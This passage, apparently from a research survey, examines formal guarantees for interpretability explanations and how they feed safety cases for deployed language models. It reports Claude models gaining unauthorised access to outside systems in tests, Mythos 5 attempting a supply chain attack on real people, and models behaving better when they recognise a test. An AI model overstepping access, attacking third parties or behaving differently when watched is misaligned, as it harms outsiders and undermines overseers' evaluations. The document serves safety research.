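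Depth makes proofs harder because errors can grow from layer to layer. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of a transformer with a simplified version and bounds the total error by adding up the blocks' errors, each weighted by how much later blocks can magnify it. With 12 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the bound is 0.12 if no block magnifies errors and about 41 if each block can double them.

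*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) defines its input region as a finite list of 1,280 prompts rather than as balls around text inputs. The task is to choose a single or double closing quotation mark. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, a circuit of three edges agreed with a simple reference program on every prompt, and the full set of proofs took 67 seconds. Running every prompt would be enough to establish this agreement, but the proofs also show that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream.

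To get this result, Somani had to rebuild the model by removing its normalization layers, replacing the attention heads in the circuit with short programs, and retraining only the parts attached to those programs. When he instead tried to extract an exact circuit for a similar task with brackets, the circuit needed all 144 heads. Somani states that the proof concerns the rebuilt model and the declared prompts, and he reports a counterexample outside those prompts. His method gives an exact, stated domain of real text, but for a circuit that someone built rather than one that training produced.

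### Guarantees about the discovery set

*Certified Circuits* tests whether a circuit would stay the same if the examples used to find it changed. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as "in" if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it and as "out" if more than τ exclude it, with an allowance for sampling error. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

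Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all the examples that differ, and the algorithm then receives the same data as before. The change can therefore lower a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − pʳ. The component keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, or r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

The image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. After one change to the set of 50 images, the inclusion rate is still at least 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, but after two it could fall to 0.31, so the certificate covers only one change.

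*Certified Circuits* describes the resulting circuit as one that "provably remains unchanged", but the proof shows only that a certified component keeps its majority, with 99.9% confidence. A rate of 0.55 is still a majority but is below the 0.95 needed for certification, so the method could abstain on that component after the change. It could also certify a component on which it had previously abstained.

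For GPT-2 small, the certificates cover between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. Covering 59 changes requires p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. That result therefore depends on different single prompts giving mostly the same edges, which is plausible when the prompts come from one template.

The researchers also took circuits found on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on other kinds of images. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-101 classifier on three of the four test sets.

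| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool standard classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Unusual poses, settings and weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |

*Certified Circuits* presents these results as evidence that the circuits generalize. But the circuits are again much more accurate than the classifier they are meant to explain, and on the first set the two must disagree on at least 87% of images. The test is also easy to pass, because it gives each circuit only images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. In an earlier version of the paper, the certified circuits got only 1% of ImageNet photographs from other classes right, compared with 83% for the full model. The researchers took this as a sign that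 the circuits are specific to their class, but a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would also get photographs from other classes wrong.

Stability under changes to the data doesn't imply faithfulness on any input. A discovery algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same ten edges would be perfectly stable, but those edges might explain nothing. Conversely, an input-robust circuit matches the model throughout its region even if replacing one image in the data would have led the search to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* argues that stability is at least a prerequisite for generalization. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results on copying circuits count against this, because circuits that shared few edges largely worked in each other's place.

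### Axioms for each stage

A proof about a circuit's output can leave open whether the explanation describes the steps correctly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the network and the proposed algorithm into matching stages. They also specify how to translate activations into the algorithm's symbols and back. Four axioms then require that, at every stage, each of these events has a probability of at most ε:

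1. The algorithm, run from the start, reaches different symbols from those in the network.
2. This stage of the algorithm, given the symbols from the network's previous stage, produces different symbols from the network's.
3. Replacing the network up to this point with the algorithm changes the final answer.
4. Replacing only this stage changes the final answer.

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. In their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses and the second tries out assignments of true and false to the variables. The clauses matched on all 80,000 test formulas, so ε for the first stage's symbols is at most 0.0000374 with 95% confidence.

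Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of 34 second-layer neurons. The simpler one, in which a neuron becomes active if any of several assignments works, had an ε of 0.309 for the neurons' states, compared with 0.182 for one based on decision trees. But substituting the simpler description into the network changed fewer final answers (ε of 0.003, compared with 0.013), so someone who checked only the output would have preferred the description that was worse at predicting the neurons.

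These values of ε hold for formulas from the same random generator and don't guarantee anything about a particular formula. They also depend on how finely one compares internal states. For a network that adds numbers modulo 113, the second stage matched perfectly when the researchers treated states with the same later effects as equal, but never matched when they rounded the values to one decimal place.

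### Compact proofs

A proof can also cover all of a model's possible inputs if it allows for some failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy. A mechanistic explanation can shorten the proof. If the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, much of the proof can compare numbers two at a time, using only 4,096 ordered pairs.

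A shorter proof usually gives a lower limit, because it has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues use this trade-off to grade explanations, rating one as better if it gives a tighter limit for the same amount of computation. But the limit is on how often the model is right, and it doesn't identify the inputs on which the explanation holds.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) recounts that later researchers proved useful limits for models that do modular addition and related operations. People wrote all of those proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The paper suggests deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers at once. Gross and colleagues identified another obstacle. Small errors with no apparent structure add up when a proof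 assumes the worst case for each one. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer guarantee the result for every input.

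## Safety claims about deployment inputs

Nobody can prove that a circuit is faithful on everything users will type, so a safety claim about a deployed model has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Engineers in fields such as healthcare, car making and high-rise building present this kind of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, applies a standard definition of the term to AI companies: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The application and environment together serve as a stated domain.

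### An argument with four premises

Suppose a company has studied how its assistant refuses requests for malicious software. It has found a detector that becomes active on such requests and a group of attention heads that turn the detector's signal into a refusal. To conclude that the assistant won't write malicious software for its users, the company needs four premises:

1. *Faithfulness.* The explanation matches the model, within a tolerance ε, on every input in the stated domain.
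2. *Containment.* Every deployment input lies in the stated domain, or a domain test flags it and another safeguard deals with it.
3. *Exclusion.* Within the stated domain, the mechanism never produces the harmful behaviour.
4. *Identity.* The deployed model is the one that the company studied.

No laboratory seems to have published this exact argument, but any claim that a known mechanism makes a model safe depends on something like it.

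A faithful explanation can still be off by up to some allowed error ε, so a claim that excludes a behavior must account for that error. For a request x for malicious software, let M(x) be the model's logit for refusing minus its logit for complying, and let E(x) be the same difference in the explanation. If |M(x) − E(x)| ≤ ε, then M(x) is guaranteed to be positive only if E(x) > ε. With ε = 1.0 and E(x) = 1.5, the model prefers refusing by at least 0.5. With E(x) = 0.6, the explanation predicts a refusal, but the model may comply.

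In practice, the premises will fail on some inputs. If faithfulness fails on a share *a* of all queries, containment on a share *b* and exclusion on a share *c*, the argument may give no protection on a share of up to *a* + *b* + *c*. A failure of identity, however, can invalidate the argument for every query.

### A small failure rate in a million queries

Testing can only put an upper bound on how often an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the company bounds the failure rate at 0.1%, which by the 3/n rule takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. At that rate, a million queries could still include about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million independent tests without a failure.

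The company can reply that a failed explanation does not necessarily mean a harmful output. The assistant may refuse many of those 1,000 queries for reasons that the explanation leaves out. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, accept that every safety case contains "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but may be true enough for the decision at hand. A circuit description that omits a few backup heads may be true enough for choosing which prompts to test next. A decision to release a model needs stronger evidence, and Barrett and colleagues note that aviation-level reliability takes massively more evidence than everyday reliability.

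This reply is reasonable, but it needs separate evidence. On average, 1,000 failures lead to less than one harmful output only if fewer than one in 1,000 of them are harmful. The explanation can't support that figure because it doesn't describe the model on these inputs.

Serious incidents can also be too rare for random tests to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other case as severe. A random sample of 3,000 of these transcripts would have had a 0.0025% chance of including one of the four.

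Targeting the search helped much more than enlarging the sample would have. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts, compared with one per 120 million in the wider search. But the narrower search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set.

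### Inputs that leave the domain

A failure rate applies to the source of inputs on which it was measured, and users' inputs may be very different. People who want malicious software try odd spellings, role-play and invented codes, and they keep whatever works. Suppose a failing prompt appears once in ten million ordinary queries. If someone publishes it and one query in 10,000 then uses it, failures rise from 0.1 to 100 per million queries. Testing a random sample of earlier queries could not have bounded this increase.

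Distance and density measures may catch a prompt full of strange characters, but they are less likely to catch ordinary words with an unusual meaning. Mahalanobis distance, for example, barely beat chance at detecting a backdoor triggered by a user's biography. An attacker who can query the domain test repeatedly can also search for prompts that pass it.

An explanation has many chances to fail over a long agent transcript, because the agent takes many steps and the input at each one includes the files, web pages and tool outputs from earlier steps. If the explanation fails on 0.1% of steps, independently of one another, a run of 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one failure. Failures in real runs would probably cluster, so fewer runs would contain any, but those runs would contain several. Transcript length also complicates the domain test. If the discovery prompts were short, a test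 that measures length will reject every long transcript, while one that ignores length will accept long transcripts without any evidence about them.

Rejecting more inputs also interrupts more ordinary use. A test that accepts 95% of ordinary queries rejects about 50,000 of every million. If each step an agent took had an independent 5% chance of rejection, 99.4% of 100-step runs would contain at least one rejected step. An agent that stopped at every rejection would be almost useless for long tasks.

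Even a more accurate test can leave many flagged queries to review. Suppose 1,000 queries in a million are failures, and the test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 10,890 queries, of which only about 8% are failures, and misses 100 failures. The company then has to decide who or what reviews the flagged queries. In the first stage of its wider search, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and used Claude to review them. Containment then also depends on the reviewer, so the safety case needs separate evidence of the reviewer's reliability.

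### Models that recognise tests

Containment can fail even when test inputs and deployment inputs look alike to people, because a model may tell them apart. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in its pre-release tests of models. The technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

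A model can recognise that it is being tested without this affecting what it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's tests of the model, uses a measure that accounts for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to something the model chose or did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

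One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 worked on a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

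Let t be 1 when the model treats an input as a test and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose the refusal mechanism works only when t = 1. If every discovery, calibration and held-out prompt has t = 1, the explanation will fit all of them and still fail on deployment inputs where t = 0. Holding out whole templates doesn't help, because the held-out templates also have t = 1. Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee, because the deployment inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

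Even if t varies across the test prompts, few of them may show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If t were 1 on 95% of 3,000 prompts, only about 150 would show this. With no failures among those 150, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2%, or 20 times the bound from the full set.

One response is to make tests more realistic. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* presents early drafts of safety arguments from Anthropic. In a discussion of it, Roger Grosse describes the aim as tests so realistic and varied that a deployed model could never be highly confident about its situation when the stakes are high. Another participant points out that some tests work even if the model recognises them. In a control evaluation, a red team gets the model to attack on purpose and checks whether the safeguards stop it. The test situations then need to be at least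 as easy to attack as the real ones. Such an evaluation gives evidence about the safeguards but not about the mechanistic explanation.

For mechanistic explanations, a better response is to replay real inputs. If a company runs the model and the circuit on a recorded deployment input, the network receives exactly the same tokens it received in deployment, so the input contains no new sign of a test. Replaying a single step works well. Letting an agent continue from that step is harder, because a simulated environment has to respond to its next action, and the response may reveal the simulation. Replays also cover only past inputs.

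Models can make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack on real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In these simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend taking bad behaviour in tests seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

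Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because good results would fit either explanation. The 25 experts UK AISI interviewed for its oversight report also disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

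### From a known mechanism to the absence of harm

The claim that a model will not behave harmfully is stronger than the claim that an explanation of it is faithful. The company's refusal circuit may correctly describe how the assistant refuses, while a component that was inactive on every prompt used to find the circuit becomes active on an unusual request and makes the model comply. An explanation can also be faithful on inputs where the model gives a harmful answer, just as a chemical model's applicability domain can include reactive compounds.

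Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate how much an intervention can establish. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, the experiment supports a claim about that intervention under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which a refusal feature identified on chat conversations did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

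A detector for harmful requests may even be an artefact of the method that found it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple probe used the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict with some success whether a review was positive or negative, although the model had learned nothing. The company should therefore check that its method doesn't find an equally good detector in a randomised copy of the assistant.

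Supporters of interpretability can answer that knowledge of mechanisms does help to predict behaviour on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict whether the model would answer correctly after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different currency symbol in a question about prices. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for IOI:

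1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find where it stores whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and save the activations at that location.
3. Insert them into several of the familiar prompts.
4. Predict a correct answer on the new prompt if the model now gives the names that the inserted value implies.

These interchange interventions test the explanation's domain by checking whether the mechanism works on a new prompt. A distance measure checks only whether the prompt is familiar. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best score based on the model's confidence in its answer.

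| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Price between two limits, new currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
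| Following an instruction, reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its advantage was large on IOI and prices, where they knew the mechanism well, and small on exam questions and instructions, where they knew only part of it. Requests for malicious software are more like the exam questions and instructions. Some early locations had a high IIA, meaning a strong causal effect, but still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early quantities whether or not its final answer is right.

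The study measures only whether answers are correct, and working malicious software would count as a correct answer. Half of the test prompts were errors by design, so the scores don't show how many false alarms the method would raise where errors are rare. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that a mechanism can help flag inputs on which it has stopped working.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give reasons for more caution in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of parentheses. In the training data, every sequence labelled "true" had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every sequence labelled "false" had neither property. A model could therefore learn either the counting rule or the nesting rule, and all 270 scored at least 99% on familiar data. Sequences such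 as "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, showed which rule a model had learned.

Models with heads that tracked misplaced parentheses on familiar data usually followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. But when Li and colleagues ablated attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, models with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, while models with the other type got better. Heads of the second type had therefore been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

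The ablation also lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar data. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. If ablating a component changes little on familiar prompts, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component won't matter on unusual ones.

More worryingly, some of the one-layer models used only the first symbol of the new sequences and answered "true" if it was an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar data, because it gets half of the "false" examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early training stayed in the network and that later training suppressed it only on familiar inputs. If so, the circuit is a small example of a mechanism that no behavioural test on familiar data would reveal.

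The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they tested different things. Huang and colleagues repeated the intervention with activations from each new input, while Li and colleagues asked whether ablation effects on familiar inputs carry over to unfamiliar ones. Interventions seem much more informative when researchers run them on the input in question, which they can't do before that input arrives. Li and colleagues also needed many models to learn which attention patterns predict which rule, and a company usually has only one model to study. Neither study supports a claim that a mechanism rules out harm on untested inputs.

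### Which model the evidence describes

Identity, in its strictest sense, is the easiest premise to establish, because a company can compare checksums, short codes computed from the weights, to confirm that the studied and deployed files are the same. But companies update their models often, and similar test results don't show that a mechanism remains after an update. In the parentheses experiment, models with the same design and training data sometimes learned different rules because their random starting weights differed. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 differed sharply in their response to one line about a test.

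The company can repeat the tests for every version of the model. This is practical if it has kept its prompts and interventions, because testing an old explanation on a new model takes much less work than finding a new one. If the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) falls, the company has to withdraw the claim or find out what changed. It also needs to repeat the tests when it changes the system prompt, even though the weights stay the same.

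A safety claim also depends on the system around the model. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An explanation could have predicted the model's commands correctly and still misled people about what those commands would do. The company therefore also needs to show that the deployed tools and permissions are the ones it studied.

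Businesses that build on another company's model are in a weaker position. Barrett and colleagues considered a fictional robot maker that wants a frontier AI agent to write its product code. They conclude that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which AI developers don't currently provide.

### Interpretability in safety cases and system cards

Safety cases for advanced AI are recent. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) noted that the leading companies had not yet published one. Only drafts existed, such as *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which cover mechanistic interpretability, AI control and the incentives that training creates.

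The interpretability sketch relies on "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. The company would monitor these features in deployment and return to a weaker model if they became active more than a handful of times. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how anyone would find them. Automatic labelling of features needs examples on which they are active, but these features should almost never be active on ordinary inputs. The company could create examples with artificial prompts, but it would then be relying on features found on those prompts to monitor deployment inputs.

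In November 2025, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic described the company's pilot risk report for Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) presents the report as the first safety case from a leading laboratory about a misaligned model. The report took six months to produce and covers nine pathways to catastrophic harm in 60 pages. Anthropic says both teams of reviewers agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

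Outside reviewers can't always test such claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer with only a report can check whether it states a domain, but needs access to the model to run a circuit on new inputs.

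The system card for Mythos 5.2 uses interpretability more narrowly, to measure how often awareness of a test affects the model's choices. The scoring rule that cheema quotes defines the scale and the sample, which is the set of audit transcripts, but it doesn't include an error rate for the internal readouts or a rule for deciding which deployment inputs resemble the audits. The scoring rule is adequate for describing the audits, but a company couldn't use the 43% figure to support containment.

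Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written text can produce safety cases that nobody properly understands, so publishing a longer document wouldn't necessarily help. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, predict, challenge and revise the argument, and to record what they don't understand. For a circuit, one good test would be to ask whoever approves a release to name three kinds of input on which the explanation has failed.

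Researchers disagree about how much assurance to expect from interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a multi-institution review, says progress in the field promises greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for interpretability as a route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes that route, which its author once believed in. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* gives companies a less than 20% chance of making such cases if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years. UK AISI takes a middle position, finding that current oversight methods largely work well but rely on properties that may not last, such as human-readable internal representations.

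These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "greater assurance" is a much lower standard than "high reliability". A circuit that correctly predicts some of a model's failures already provides greater assurance. High reliability would require all four premises to hold with failure rates far lower than anyone has shown for a language model, so the doubters have the better case about high reliability for now.

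### What distance, density and leverage can support

The company can use the chemists' measures to flag unfamiliar inputs and send them to a slower check, such as counterfactual simulation, as long as it knows roughly how many failures occur on inputs that look familiar and so go unflagged. Leverage is a suitable measure if the detector for harmful requests is a linear probe fitted by least squares.

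Density estimates are also useful for choosing tests. A company with millions of logged queries can't run interchange interventions on all of them, but it can rank them by density and sample the sparse regions more heavily. It should still run some tests in dense regions, where a failure would affect more users.

A third use is to narrow the claim. Suppose an explanation fails on 1,000 queries in a million, and a density test accepts 600,000 of the million, including only 100 of the failures. The failure rate among accepted queries is then about 0.017%, and the company can make its claim for these alone. The other 400,000 queries need a different safeguard. The company has to measure whether density separates failures this well, and no published test on circuits has shown that it does.

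None of these measures can show that no failure lies inside the boundary. They depend on where inputs lie in descriptor space, and the explanation can fail at any point there, including the densest. Ruling this out takes a further assumption about how fast the gap between explanation and model can change. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance and equals g at a tested input, the explanation holds everywhere within

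(ε − g) / L

of that input. With ε = 1.0, g = 0.4 and L = 0.5, this radius is 1.2. A distance measure would then give a real guarantee, but only if L is a proven limit for the whole region and the descriptors include everything that affects the gap. An L estimated from sampled prompts would miss a component that becomes active only between them.
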